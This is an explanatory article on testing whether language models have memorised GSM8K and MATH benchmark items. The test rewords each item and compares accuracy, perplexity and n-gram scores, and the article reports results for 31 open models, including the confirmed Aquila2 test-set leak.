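# Paraphrasing maths benchmark questions to test whether language models have memorised them

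## Why a reworded question can reveal a memorised one

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers on which researchers score language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model's accuracy is the share of questions for which its final answer is correct. People treat this score as a measure of skill, so they expect a model that solves 80% of a set of arithmetic problems to solve about 80% of similar new problems. The score is unreliable as a measure of skill if the model's training data, the text it learned from, included the benchmark's questions or solutions, because some of the correct answers may come from recall. Researchers call this contamination. One test for it uses a second language model to reword each question while keeping the numbers and the answer the same, and then compares the first model's results on the two versions.

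### GSM8K and MATH

Studies of this test work mainly with two public benchmarks. One is OpenAI's GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K). *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes about 8,500 word problems that human writers composed for the benchmark. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. Developers may train their models on the training split but should use the test split only for scoring. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* lists 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems.

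The sample problem on that card begins "Natalia sold clips to 48 of her friends in April". She sold half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. A step-by-step solution follows the question. One sentence gives 48/2 = 24 clips for May, the next gives 48 + 24 = 72 for the total, and the last line repeats 72 after four hash signs. The solution also repeats each sum inside double angle brackets so that a calculator program can do the arithmetic.

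MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Their worked solutions use LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, and put the final answer in a box so that a scoring program can find it and compare it with the key. At release, the best model the team tested got 6.9% of the problems right. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right on a sample of 20.

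OpenAI commissioned GSM8K's problems, so they were not on the web before the benchmark was released. MATH's problems come from competitions that go back decades, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that anyone can collect many of the problems from a website run by the maths-education company Art of Problem Solving. A model could therefore learn MATH questions from pages unrelated to the benchmark.

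### How the problems get into training data

Developers train language models largely on text scraped from the Internet. For *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine over 46 terabytes of such text and searched it for benchmark questions. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and labelled it "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces appeared anywhere in the text. In the January 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 5.5% of a sample of 1,000 GSM8K test questions were dirty, against 0.6% of MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. In the next snapshot, the rates were 0.8% for GSM8K and 7.8% for MATH-500. The rates seem to depend heavily on which pages each crawl collected. The same search found 0.6% of MATH-500 in the Pile, a text collection that stops in 2020, the year before MATH appeared, which is consistent with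 the competition problems having circulated before the benchmark was released.

The team also traced some matches back to their pages. Some benchmarks had taken their questions from the web. Other benchmarks and online quizzes had copied questions from GSM8K, and blogs and research papers quote benchmark items as examples. None of this proves that a given model learned the questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues note in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) that developers commonly delete training text that shares too many runs of words with a benchmark. This kind of filter catches copies better than rewordings.

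Developers can also add benchmark text to training data deliberately or by accident. In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) cite OpenAI's technical report as stating that GPT-4's training data included the GSM8K and MATH training splits to improve its mathematics. They also mention that the developer of the Aquila2 models accidentally exposed them to the whole GSM8K test split.

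Contamination still affects current benchmarks, including some outside mathematics. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, a set of 500 programming tasks. Every leading model OpenAI tested, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks.

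### Leaks of different kinds

How much a leak helps a model depends on what leaked. Xu and colleagues separate an input leak, in which only the question appears in the training data, from an input-output leak, in which the answer appears with it. A model trained on the question alone has seen its wording but still has to work out the answer. If the training data also included the worked solution, the model may have memorised every step. Input-output leaks also seem to be more common. Of the contaminated questions that Xu, Liu and colleagues found in the January 2025 crawl, across all the benchmarks they checked, 58% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, 6% with the answer in ordinary prose, and about 30% without the answer.

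A leak can also be verbatim, containing the exact benchmark text, or reworded, containing a paraphrase of it. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds two looser forms, the question's source document and later discussion of the benchmark, and treats all of these as inflating scores by different mechanisms and to different degrees.

Training on a benchmark's training split is legitimate, but it makes models harder to compare. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that has seen three GSM8K-style questions with one that has seen 10,000. For the second model, answering another such question may be closer to muscle memory than to reasoning, even if the question is new. If one developer discloses such training and another does not, readers of a league table cannot tell what they are comparing. Leakage of the test split is worse, because the score then no longer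 shows how the model would do on unseen problems of the same sort.

A model can also store a leaked question without the stored copy changing its answer, as Magar and Schwartz found in earlier work that *Excess Separability* draws on. For example, it may recognise the question about Natalia's clips and still work out the answer, 72, for itself.

### Why outsiders test behaviour

The direct way to find out whether a model saw a question is to search its training data, but for most commercial models nobody outside the company can do that. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much AI developers disclose, reports an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and lists training data among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. Even with access to the data, checking is slow and incomplete. The *Infini-gram mini* index took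 50 days to build on a single machine, and its exact matching can miss a question if a few of its words have changed.

Outsiders therefore study how the model behaves. One method compares how well it predicts the text of a benchmark's training and test splits, since it should predict familiar text better. Xu and colleagues point out that a model that saw both splits can produce the same even result as a model that saw neither. The comparison needs text the model has certainly not seen. Newly released exam questions would qualify, but it is hard to find ones that match a benchmark in style and difficulty, and harder still to do so for every benchmark. Rewording the benchmark's own questions avoids that search by giving each question a close match.

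### The argument for paraphrasing

Here is one way to reword Natalia's problem and its solution:

> During April, 48 of Natalia's friends bought clips from her. Her clip sales in May were half as large. How many clips did she sell over the two months?
>
> May's sales came to 48/2 = 24 clips. Together the two months make 48 + 24 = 72.

Rewording the question does not change the arithmetic, so a model that can do it should get 72 from either version. A model that relies on a stored copy of the original should do worse, because the familiar wording that cued its answer is gone. Nwadike and colleagues define memorisation in similar terms, as near-exact reproduction of previously seen text that typically succeeds only when the wording changes little. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) predicts that if familiarity with the wording inflates a score, accuracy should fall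 as the wording moves away from the training text.

Researchers reword the whole benchmark and subtract the model's score on the paraphrases from its score on the originals. The difference is the paraphrase gap. Reading this gap as a sign of memorisation assumes that the paraphrases have the same meaning and difficulty as the originals, and that the model has not seen the paraphrases.

Rewording a problem can easily change its difficulty. The original problem gives the number of friends who bought clips in April but not how many clips each bought, so the solver has to assume one apiece. Rewriting this as "48 friends each bought one clip" keeps the answer at 72 but makes the problem a little easier by removing that guess, which would hide some memorisation if there was any. A clumsy or long-winded rewrite makes the problem harder and can make a model seem to have memorised the original when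 it hasn't.

A change of meaning does more harm. If "half as large" turns into "half as large again", May's sales become 72 and the total becomes 120, but the answer key still has 72, so a correct answer is marked wrong. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, used a script to check that their rewordings kept every number and the final answer. Such a script would catch a 48 changed to 84 but would miss "half as large again", which changes no numeral, so somebody also has to read the rewrites. Opoku and Banahene read only a prioritised part of theirs, after the results were in.

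The third assumption is that the model has not already been trained on reworded versions of the questions. Xu and colleagues point out that developers sometimes paraphrase or reformat benchmark data before training on it, in which case the new wording may be as familiar to the model as the original. Opoku and Banahene kept their rewordings private until they had finished scoring. This keeps their exact sentences out of training data, but not other people's paraphrases of the same problems.

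### What the gap is made of

Since the assumptions never hold perfectly, it helps to write the gap as a sum:

*observed gap = memorisation effect + difficulty shift + noise*

Opoku and Banahene supply the first two terms, under slightly different names, and sampling error supplies the last.

The memorisation effect is the advantage that earlier exposure gives a model on the original wording beyond any advantage it gives on the rewording. Suppose that training on a batch of questions raises a model's accuracy by ten points on those questions and by seven on the rewordings, because the model has learned how the problems work as well as how they are worded. Exposure then adds only three points to the gap between the two scores. Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four small models on GSM8K questions and found, on average, some carry-over to the rewordings in every one. The memorisation effect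 therefore measures only the benefit tied to the original wording, which may be much less than the whole benefit.

The difficulty shift is the score gap between original and reworded questions that the same model would show if it had not been trained on the benchmark. It can be positive or negative. It includes changes that make questions harder or easier for everyone, as well as the model's own sensitivity to phrasing, which can change its answers even without a leak. Researchers cannot observe the shift directly, because they would need a copy of the model with the same abilities but no exposure to the benchmark. Human ratings of the two versions are not enough, since wording that people find equally clear may still cause errors in a particular model. The best available substitute is to write new problems, which the model cannot have memorised, and measure the gap when those are reworded.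 This estimate applies to the benchmark only if rewording affects both sets of problems in about the same way.

The measured gap between scores on original and reworded questions is noisy because the number of questions is limited. With one rewording per question, each question contributes +1 if the model gets only the original right, −1 if it gets only the rewording right, and 0 if the two results agree. The gap is the average of these values, so it can be small even when many results change, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Opoku and Banahene gave 200 GSM8K questions to OLMo-2-7B, an open model, with two rewordings of each. Its results differed between the original and the rewordings on 58 questions, but the average gap was 1.5 points, with a margin of error of 4.5 points either way. On a sample of that size, a gap of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

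### Final answers and predictable text

Researchers can apply the comparison to two different outputs of a model. One is the final answer, which is scored for accuracy. Developers publish this figure, and anyone who can send questions to a model can measure it. A gap in accuracy directly estimates how much of the score depends on the familiar wording. However, a strong model can reach the correct answer whether or not it remembers the problem. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation for the leading models of 2024, which did about as well on newly written problems as on GSM8K. These models may have seen GSM8K in training but also have learned to solve such problems.

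The other is how predictable the text is. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and text it has seen many times becomes easier to predict. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a passage. Because lower values mean better prediction, researchers subtract the original's perplexity from the reworded version's, so that a positive gap still suggests memorisation. N-gram accuracy measures how often a model, given the start of an item, continues it with exactly the next *n* tokens. Both measures can detect a memorised worked solution even when the model would have found the answer without it, so the test rewords the solutions as well as the questions. Many companies that sell access to their models do not release the token probabilities used to calculate perplexity, but n-gram accuracy can be calculated from the text the model writes.

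Comparing probabilities and comparing accuracy can give different results. In one of Opoku and Banahene's tests, on a set of multiple-choice science questions called ARC-Challenge, the small model Phi-3-mini assigned higher probability to its chosen answers under the original wording, but its accuracy was practically the same on both versions. The probability result was one of ten such tests and is not statistically significant after correcting for that number, so it is weak evidence about this model. It does illustrate how familiarity with a wording could raise a model's probabilities without raising its accuracy.

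## How the problems and solutions are rewritten and scored

In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, published in April 2024, Xu and colleagues developed the idea of rewording a benchmark into a full procedure. Without requiring the model to solve any problems, they compared how well it predicts the text of GSM8K and MATH items with how well it predicts reworded copies. They then checked whether the difference was larger on the training split than on the test split. If a developer trained the model on the published training split and nothing else from the benchmark, the difference should be large on the training split and small on the test split.

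### Rewording question and solution together

In each request, the team gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a question and its worked solution, and it returned reworded versions of both. The solution has to be reworded because one of the two measures is calculated only from the solution. If the solution kept its old wording, a model that had memorised it could predict most of it from the first few words, even if the question was reworded, and there would be little or no gap between the model's scores on the original and reworded versions.

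Xu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to make three reworded copies of each benchmark. They set its temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to 0.7, and limited each choice to the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. With these settings, the same request usually produces different wording each time. Averaging over three copies reduces the effect of any one odd rewrite. It does not remove patterns of phrasing that GPT-3.5 repeats in all three, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may introduce this kind of bias.

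The prompts for the two benchmarks are nearly the same. Both give GPT-3.5 the role of "a mathematics problem rewriter" and list four instructions. The first three are to use "new expressions and sentence structures", preserve "the essence of the problem and the answer", and stay close to the original in content and style. The fourth concerns format and depends on the benchmark. For GSM8K, GPT-3.5 has to put the final answer on the last line after four hash signs, as the benchmark does. For MATH, it has to copy any drawing code in full, since some problems include a diagram written in the graphics language Asymptote. Neither prompt has a specific rule about keeping the numbers in the question the same, beyond the instruction to preserve the "essence" of the problem.

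GPT-3.5 is instructed to change the wording but keep the style. The wording should differ enough that a memorised text no longer matches. A change in style could make the copy harder to predict for every model, including one that had never seen the benchmark.

One of the team's examples illustrates the compromise. In the GSM8K original, Hana "sold 4/7 of her stamp collection" for 28 dollars, and the task is to find what the whole collection would have earned. In the reworded version, she received the money "by selling 4/7 of her stamp collection". In the original solution, one seventh of the collection comes to 28/4 = 7 dollars, and "as a result, the entire collection represents" 7 × 7 = 49 dollars. GPT-3.5 changed this wording to "Consequently, the total value of her entire collection is".

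The paraphrased solution keeps the numbers, the order of the steps, the sums in calculator brackets and much of the wording. For example, both solutions contain the phrase "sold 4/7 of her collection". Memorising the original would therefore also help a model with parts of the paraphrase, so the gap between the two would be smaller than with a freer rewrite.

Each prompt also contains one finished example for GPT-3.5 to imitate, and the one for MATH slightly changes the problem. The original gives two equations in *x*, *y* and *a*, states that they have a solution when *x* = 2, and asks for *a*. The example rewording begins "Examine if the pair of equations given below has a solution", which turns a given fact into something to check. The answer is still 26/3, but this is an odd change for GPT-3.5 to imitate in other problems.

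### Perplexity of the solution

Xu and colleagues put the question and solution together, with the marker "Answer:" between them, and calculated perplexity over the solution only. For a question *q* and a solution of *m* tokens, *s*₁ to *s*ₘ, it is

*perplexity = exp( −(1/m) × Σ log p(sᵢ | q, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) )*

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, given the question and the solution so far. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the solution, flips the sign and takes the exponential. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which means the model predicted every token with certainty. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/3 would have a perplexity of 3.

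The model is given the question as context, but only the solution is scored. Developers often train a model on question-and-solution pairs by correcting only its errors in the solution. This may leave little trace of the question's wording, so including the question in the average could make memorisation harder to detect.

### N-gram accuracy over the whole item

For n-gram accuracy, the team joined each question and solution with a space and picked five starting points in the combined text. At each one they gave the model everything up to that point and let it continue, always taking its likeliest next token. The continuation counts as correct only if its first *n* tokens are exactly those of the original. Over a benchmark of *S* items,

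*n-gram accuracy = (1 / 5S) × Σ Σ I(predicted n tokens = actual n tokens)*

where *I* is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over all items and their five starting points. The earliest permitted starting point is the second position, so that the model always has something to go on. The team used *n* = 5 and *n* = 10.

The longer version is much stricter because the probability of a run is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, a run of five has a probability of 0.59 and a run of ten has a probability of 0.35.

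In Hana's solution, a model might have to continue after "so 1/7 of her". The next word, "collection", is easy to guess. The original then uses "represents", where most writers would put "is worth" or "costs", so a model that gets this right has either memorised the item or learned GSM8K's usual phrasing. Other correct continuations are not evidence of memorisation. After 28/4 = inside the calculator brackets, any competent model can fill in the 7, close the brackets and write the 7 again.

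So a model that has never seen the item will still get some continuations right. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this happens on seven open models in a related test, in which a model completes a maths question from its first part. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's ending was close enough to the true one to count as a match in 31.5% of cases when at most eight words were missing, and in 5.5% when at least 25 were missing.

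Anand also used problems from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which was held after all seven models had been released. When given 80% of the question, the models completed 6.2% of these problems exactly, often because only a stock request such as "Find m+n" was left. They completed none when given 40% or 60%. Five tokens is usually less than eight words, so a single correct 5-gram is very weak evidence of memorisation.

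The reworded copy serves as the control. It has the same numbers and the same sums in about the same places, so the calculator brackets should be just as easy for a model in both versions. Shared stock phrases would be a smaller worry anyway, since Anand found they explained only 21% of the matches in his test. Most of the rest seemed to come from questions whose beginning largely determines their end, and rewording usually preserves that.

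Xu and colleagues also used n-gram accuracy to pick out single items. If a model gets all five 5-grams of an item right, they treat the item as a suspected leak. Looser versions accept near matches, for training data that someone had lightly edited. One of them requires each continuation to have an edit-distance similarity above 0.9, a score based on how many characters one would have to insert, delete or replace. (The formula in their appendix gives the distance, so it has to be subtracted from 1 for that threshold to make sense.)

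Exact matching is sensitive to format. A model that learned GSM8K solutions ending in "The answer is" will write that where the benchmark has four hash signs, and score zero at that point even if it has memorised the problem. Perplexity is less sensitive because every token to which the model assigned a high probability still improves the score.

### From two scores to one number

The procedure then takes three steps. Write *M*(original) for a model's score on the original items and *M*(reworded) for its average score on the three reworded copies. The paraphrase gap is

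*Δ = M(original) − M(reworded)*

For perplexity the subtraction goes the other way round.

A gap of two points means more for a model that scores 10 than for one that scores 40, and scores depend heavily on a model's size and general ability. The team therefore divided the gap by the original score:

*δ = Δ / M(original) × 100%*

This percentage gap makes models easier to compare, but it magnifies small differences when the original score is low. The small Microsoft model Phi-2 scored 8.61 in 10-gram accuracy on GSM8K's training split and 6.77 on the reworded copies, so Δ is only 1.84 points but δ is 21.37%. Xu and colleagues warn that a large δ is less reliable when Δ is small. The percentages for the two measures are also on different scales. For n-gram accuracy, δ cannot exceed 100% because the reworded score cannot fall below zero, but for perplexity it has no upper limit, and a rise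 from 1.5 to 4.5 would give 200%.

Some of δ may come from GPT-3.5's style and not from the model's memory. To remove that part, the team calculated δ separately for the two splits and took the difference:

*difference = δ(training) − δ(test)*

If rewording makes items from both splits harder to predict by about the same percentage, the subtraction cancels that effect and leaves the model's extra familiarity with the training split. A clearly positive difference points to a leak of the training split, and a clearly negative one to a leak of the test split. A difference near zero is ambiguous, because the subtraction also cancels a leak that affected both splits equally. In that case, Xu and colleagues recommend checking whether Δ and δ are high on both splits, and looking at the items for which the model predicts all five 5-grams correctly.

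### One case in full

To test Qwen-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for example, the team took 3,000 random items from GSM8K's training split and all 1,319 from the test split. The model continued each item from five starting points, producing 15,000 continuations for the training split and 6,595 for the test split.

On the original training items, Qwen-7B got 38.47% of the 5-grams right. On the three reworded copies it scored 21.37, 21.85 and 21.33, an average of 21.52. So

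*Δ(training) = 38.47 − 21.52 = 16.95*

*δ(training) = 16.95 / 38.47 = 44.06%*

On the test split it scored 22.30 on the originals and 20.15, 20.86 and 20.20 on the copies, an average of 20.40. So

*Δ(test) = 22.30 − 20.40 = 1.90*

*δ(test) = 1.90 / 22.30 = 8.52%*

The difference is 44.06 − 8.52 = 35.54 percentage points.

The raw scores support the same conclusion. In their original wording, the training items were 16 points easier to predict than the test items. After rewording, the two splits were about one point apart. Nearly all of Qwen-7B's advantage on the training split depended on the exact wording, which is hard to explain unless the model had seen that wording in training. Scores for the three copies also differ by no more than about 0.7 points on either split, so luck in the rewording cannot explain a gap of 17 points.

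### Leaking the items on purpose

To check that the procedure detects leaks, Xu and colleagues created leaks deliberately. They drew two sets of 1,000 items from each benchmark, trained the open model Mistral-7B on one (the "seen" set) but not the other (the "unseen" set), and had both reworded three times. The seen set represents a leaked training split, and the unseen set represents a clean test split.

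The model was trained in two ways. In the first, called pre-training, it learns to predict the whole item, including the question. In the second, supervised fine-tuning, it is given the question and learns to predict only the solution. Both methods went through the GSM8K items 20 times and the MATH items 8 times. The table gives the percentage gaps before and after training.

| Benchmark and measure | Training on the seen set | δ seen (%) | δ unseen (%) | Difference (points) |
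|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 5-gram accuracy | None | 7.56 | 2.71 | 4.85 |
| | Fine-tuning | 17.88 | 9.13 | 8.75 |
| | Pre-training | 20.41 | 11.97 | 8.44 |
| MATH, 5-gram accuracy | None | 7.67 | 7.74 | −0.07 |
| | Fine-tuning | 18.09 | 8.02 | 10.07 |
| | Pre-training | 19.17 | 10.94 | 8.23 |
| GSM8K, perplexity | None | −0.31 | 0.63 | −0.94 |
| | Fine-tuning | 41.22 | 21.88 | 19.34 |
| | Pre-training | 34.33 | 18.99 | 15.34 |
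| MATH, perplexity | None | 12.45 | 11.65 | 0.80 |
| | Fine-tuning | 37.91 | 14.66 | 23.25 |
| | Pre-training | 35.26 | 15.22 | 20.04 |

The difference rose in all eight comparisons, and fine-tuning raised it more than pre-training every time. Xu and colleagues take this consistent order as evidence that the pipeline works, and it does work for detecting the direction of the change.

The sizes of the gains are more troubling. After Mistral-7B was fine-tuned on GSM8K, its 5-gram accuracy rose by 31 points on the seen items (from 17.06 to 48.22), 24 points on reworded copies of those items, and 25 points on unseen items. Most of the gain therefore came from learning the general style of GSM8K items, including their short sentences and calculator brackets, rather than from memorising particular problems.

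Learning the style also raised δ in perplexity on the unseen GSM8K items, from 0.63% to 21.88%. GPT-3.5's paraphrases presumably lack some of the mannerisms the model had just learned. A 20% gap on a test split therefore doesn't prove that the split leaked, since training on other items from the same benchmark can produce it. This is a strong reason to compare δ across splits rather than read it on its own.

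The team describes the experiment as estimating an upper bound, because it trains the model directly on the benchmark. But Qwen-7B's difference of 35.54 is about four times the largest difference in 5-gram accuracy on GSM8K that the deliberate leak produced. One possible reason is that Mistral-7B's extra training used only benchmark items, so the unseen set and the copies became easier along with the seen set. A model trained on GSM8K among a huge amount of other text might memorise items without picking up the style as much. Whatever the reason, the experiment cannot show how much leakage a difference of, say, 15 points represents. Xu and colleagues do not propose a cut-off, arguing that any threshold would depend on the model's size, how its developer trained it and how much of the data leaked.

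### What the untrained model shows about small values

The rows without training should serve as a baseline, because the model had not yet trained on either the seen or the unseen items. Xu and colleagues write that the difference between the two sets is essentially zero at this stage. It is within a point of zero in three of the four cases, but for 5-gram accuracy on GSM8K it is 4.85, more than half of the 8.75 measured after 20 passes through the seen items.

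Chance is the most likely explanation. Each set has 1,000 items and 5,000 continuations. The gap was 1.29 points on the seen set, or about 65 continuations, and 0.45 points on the unseen set, or about 23, so the discrepancy is about 42 continuations. If the continuations were independent, a score of 17% would have a standard error of about half a point, which is 3% of the score. Noise in one score could therefore shift δ by around three points, and the difference depends on four scores. When the team measured the same untrained model on the larger samples from GSM8K's two splits, the difference was only 0.96.

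So a difference of four or five points in 5-gram δ is no evidence of a leak on samples of this size, and a difference of eight or nine is weak evidence by itself. Perplexity looks steadier and shows a far clearer separation. Its differences were −0.94 and 0.80 before the leak and 15 to 23 after it, although these results come from one model and one draw of items.

MATH shows a different problem. Before training on the seen set, the model already had a perplexity δ of 12.45% on that set and 11.65% on the unseen set. Each sample had 1,000 problems, and the two values are too close for chance to be the main cause. GPT-3.5's rewording of competition solutions may simply be harder to predict, or Mistral-7B's original training data may have included much of MATH, which is quite possible because the problems had been on the web for years. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because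 nobody outside the company knows what was in that data. Either way, a perplexity δ of 12% on MATH can't count against a model. Subtracting one split's δ from the other's removes the offset, but if both splits had leaked into the original training data, it also removes the evidence of that leak.

### Other rules for rewording

Later researchers set stricter limits on what may change. *LogitTrace*, by He, Zhao and colleagues, used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to reword competition problems and test whether leak detectors would still recognise them. The temperature was again 0.7. The prompt tells the model to "Keep ALL numbers and LaTeX expressions exactly the same" and covers only the problem, not its solution.

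Keeping the numbers and formulas fixed preserves the answer key, and a script can check that the rule was followed. But it also leaves some of the most recognisable parts of the text unchanged. In the MATH problem with two equations, only the few words around the equations can change, so a model that had memorised the problem could still recognise it from the formulas. The rule matters less for GSM8K, whose problems are mostly prose.

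Even when the formulas were left unchanged, the detectors flagged far fewer problems after rewording. He and colleagues tried one that flags a problem if the model can complete it exactly when given part of it. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it flagged 100% of the supposedly leaked problems in their original wording and 16.7% after rewording. The 100% was guaranteed, because the team had used the same test to select those problems. A perplexity test, which was not used to select them, flagged 87.6% before rewording and 29.2% after.

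The team also had GPT-4o-mini make a version with only "minor linguistic perturbations". The two tests flagged 15.8% and 19.0% on this version, no more than on the full rewording. Light rewording seems to be enough to break exact prediction, so the caution in the prompts for GSM8K and MATH may be less of a drawback than it might appear.

Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used a heavier rewrite in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*. They told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to "Significantly rephrase" each GSM8K question, keep all numbers and the final answer, and leave out any solution. They wanted the new questions as training data for a deliberate leak of the benchmark. Because they left the published worked solutions unchanged, a model trained on these items sees reworded questions with verbatim solutions.

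Items with a paraphrased question and an unchanged solution would suit some measures but not others. Accuracy depends only on the question that the model receives, so leaving the solution unchanged makes no difference. Comparing the solution's perplexity under the original and paraphrased questions would show how much the model relies on the question's wording to recall the solution, but it could miss a solution that the model has memorised.

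Another rule is to change the numbers as well as the words and recalculate the solution, as Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) did for their comparison set in *The Illusion of Reasoning*. A memorised answer to the original question is then wrong, but the items are new problems rather than paraphrases.

GPT-3.5 could see the solution while rewriting, which helps it keep the question and solution consistent but may lead it to include a step of the working in the question. This can still happen when the solution is withheld. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), the rewriting model never received the answers. Yet where one question described a character with five pen pals who had stopped writing to two of them, the model wrote "the remaining 3", which did the subtraction for the solver.

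Of the 400 rewordings in the same audit, 13 (3.25%) no longer had the same set of numbers as the original. Six, all in GSM8K, broke off mid-sentence. Eight GSM8K questions had rewordings that were identical to each other, so asking for several versions does not guarantee different ones. Xu and colleagues give no comparable count for GPT-3.5's copies. If a similar share of those had faults, the average over a whole benchmark would change only slightly, but the faults could partly explain a difference of a few points between splits.

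## What the test showed for 31 models on GSM8K and MATH

Xu and colleagues ran the procedure on 31 open models downloaded between August 2023 and April 2024. The models include most of the well-known open ones of the time, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi. All are now several generations old, so the results describe how developers trained models in 2023 and early 2024. The GSM8K samples were as large as in the Qwen-7B example, and for MATH the team drew 3,000 random items from each split.

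### GSM8K

The table gives 5-gram accuracy for 11 of the models, with the original items before the slash and the reworded copies after it. The last two columns give the training split's percentage gap minus the test split's.

| Model | Training split (%) | Test split (%) | Difference, 5-gram (points) | Difference, perplexity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 38.47 / 21.52 | 22.30 / 20.40 | 35.54 | 25.81 |
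| Qwen-14B | 48.17 / 23.85 | 25.64 / 21.71 | 35.16 | 26.94 |
| InternLM2-7B | 34.76 / 17.73 | 20.24 / 16.42 | 30.12 | 64.75 |
| Aquila2-7B | 28.69 / 12.87 | 16.33 / 11.12 | 23.24 | 75.25 |
| Aquila2-34B | 37.18 / 17.00 | 22.24 / 15.31 | 23.12 | 39.78 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 61.25 / 29.03 | 38.65 / 27.16 | 22.87 | 10.30 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 25.70 / 19.41 | 20.79 / 18.54 | 13.65 | 28.76 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 32.07 / 24.78 | 31.28 / 24.66 | 1.57 | 5.43 |
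| Mistral-7B | 17.07 / 16.01 | 17.13 / 16.23 | 0.96 | −0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.98 / 12.74 | 13.32 / 12.79 | −2.13 | −0.88 |
| InternLM2-7B-Base | 11.97 / 12.16 | 12.33 / 12.13 | −3.21 | −0.83 |

Seven models stood out, with 5-gram differences of about 23 to 36 points: three Qwen models, two InternLM2 models from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and two Aquila2 models from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). By comparison, the difference was 0.96 for Mistral-7B and −2.13 for Llama-3-8B. Qwen-14B correctly predicted 48% of the 5-grams in the original training items and 24% in the reworded ones, while Mistral-7B's score fell by only about one point on either split when the items were reworded.

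A negative difference would suggest that the test split had leaked, but Llama-3-8B's is too small to support that. Chance can shift the difference by a few points on samples of this size, and 17 of the 31 models lie between −3.2 and 4.5. The other 14 are above 6, which fits Xu and colleagues' conclusion that about half the models may have used the benchmarks' training data. Thirteen of these 14 also have perplexity differences above 5. The exception is Phi-2, whose difference is 10.60 for 5-gram accuracy but −2.03 for perplexity. Its 5-gram accuracy fell by less than three points even on the training split, which is too small a drop to give a reliable percentage.

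The smaller differences in this group are harder to interpret. Yi-6B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, has differences of 9.05 and 5.30, which could reflect a small leak or a large one that left little trace. The deliberate leak gave Mistral-7B a 5-gram difference of only 8 to 9 points. A result for one model also may not hold for others in its family. Baichuan2-13B is at 17.85 and Baichuan2-7B at −2.06, so the two probably did not learn from the same data in the same way.

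The same seven models rank highest when the test uses ten-token continuations (10-grams). The 5-gram figures are safer to quote, however, because the 10-gram tables contain errors. These tables give the percentage gaps for Llama-3-8B and Grok-1 as fractions, and they list almost identical Llama-3-8B scores for GSM8K and MATH.

### Why a high difference is not proof of cheating

A high difference suggests that a model was trained on the benchmark's training split, which developers are allowed to use. Xu and colleagues object to missing documentation, but state beside their main chart that the measure "does not imply cheating".

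InternLM2 provides the best check on this interpretation because its developers released versions of each model from before and after a late stage of training. According to *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), this stage used about 24 billion tokens of selected material, roughly 1% of the total, to improve skills such as reasoning and mathematics. Some of the material came from open datasets on Hugging Face. The developers say they removed "test set related data" and ran a contamination test, but they do not mention removing training splits.

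Before that stage, InternLM2-7B-Base scored about the same on the GSM8K training items (11.97%) and the reworded copies (12.16%). After it, InternLM2-7B scored 34.76% on the training items and 17.73% on the reworded copies. The model must have learned the exact wording of the training items during that stage, and the test detected the change.

On the test split, the gap grew from 0.20 to 3.82 points. This does not necessarily mean that the test split leaked too, because Mistral-7B had a gap of 3.84 points on unseen GSM8K items after fine-tuning on other items from the benchmark.

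Alibaba's documentation also fits the GSM8K results. In *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), Bai, Bai and colleagues write that they added instruction data (example tasks with their answers) to Qwen's pre-training, after removing any sample that shared a run of 13 tokens with the test sets used in their evaluation. This filter excludes questions from the test splits but not the training splits. Qwen-7B's gap of 17 points on the GSM8K training split and 2 on the test split is about what one would expect from this filter.

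### The confirmed leak in Aquila2

BAAI, the developer of Aquila2, confirmed that the GSM8K test split had leaked into the model's training data. Its notice on the model's Hugging Face page said that a mathematical dataset of more than two million samples, recommended by an outside team, contained all 1,319 test items. The dataset had been deduplicated and checked for quality, but not searched for GSM8K's test problems. BAAI withdrew the GSM8K scores and began searching all two trillion tokens of its data for other test sets. *Aquila2 Technical Report* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeats the admission and advises against using Aquila2's GSM8K results in comparisons.

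Aquila2 is therefore a rare case in which outsiders can check the test's result against a known fact. The difference between the splits is misleading here. It is 23 points for both models, which suggests that they memorised the training split, and a reader who saw only this number might conclude that the test split was clean.

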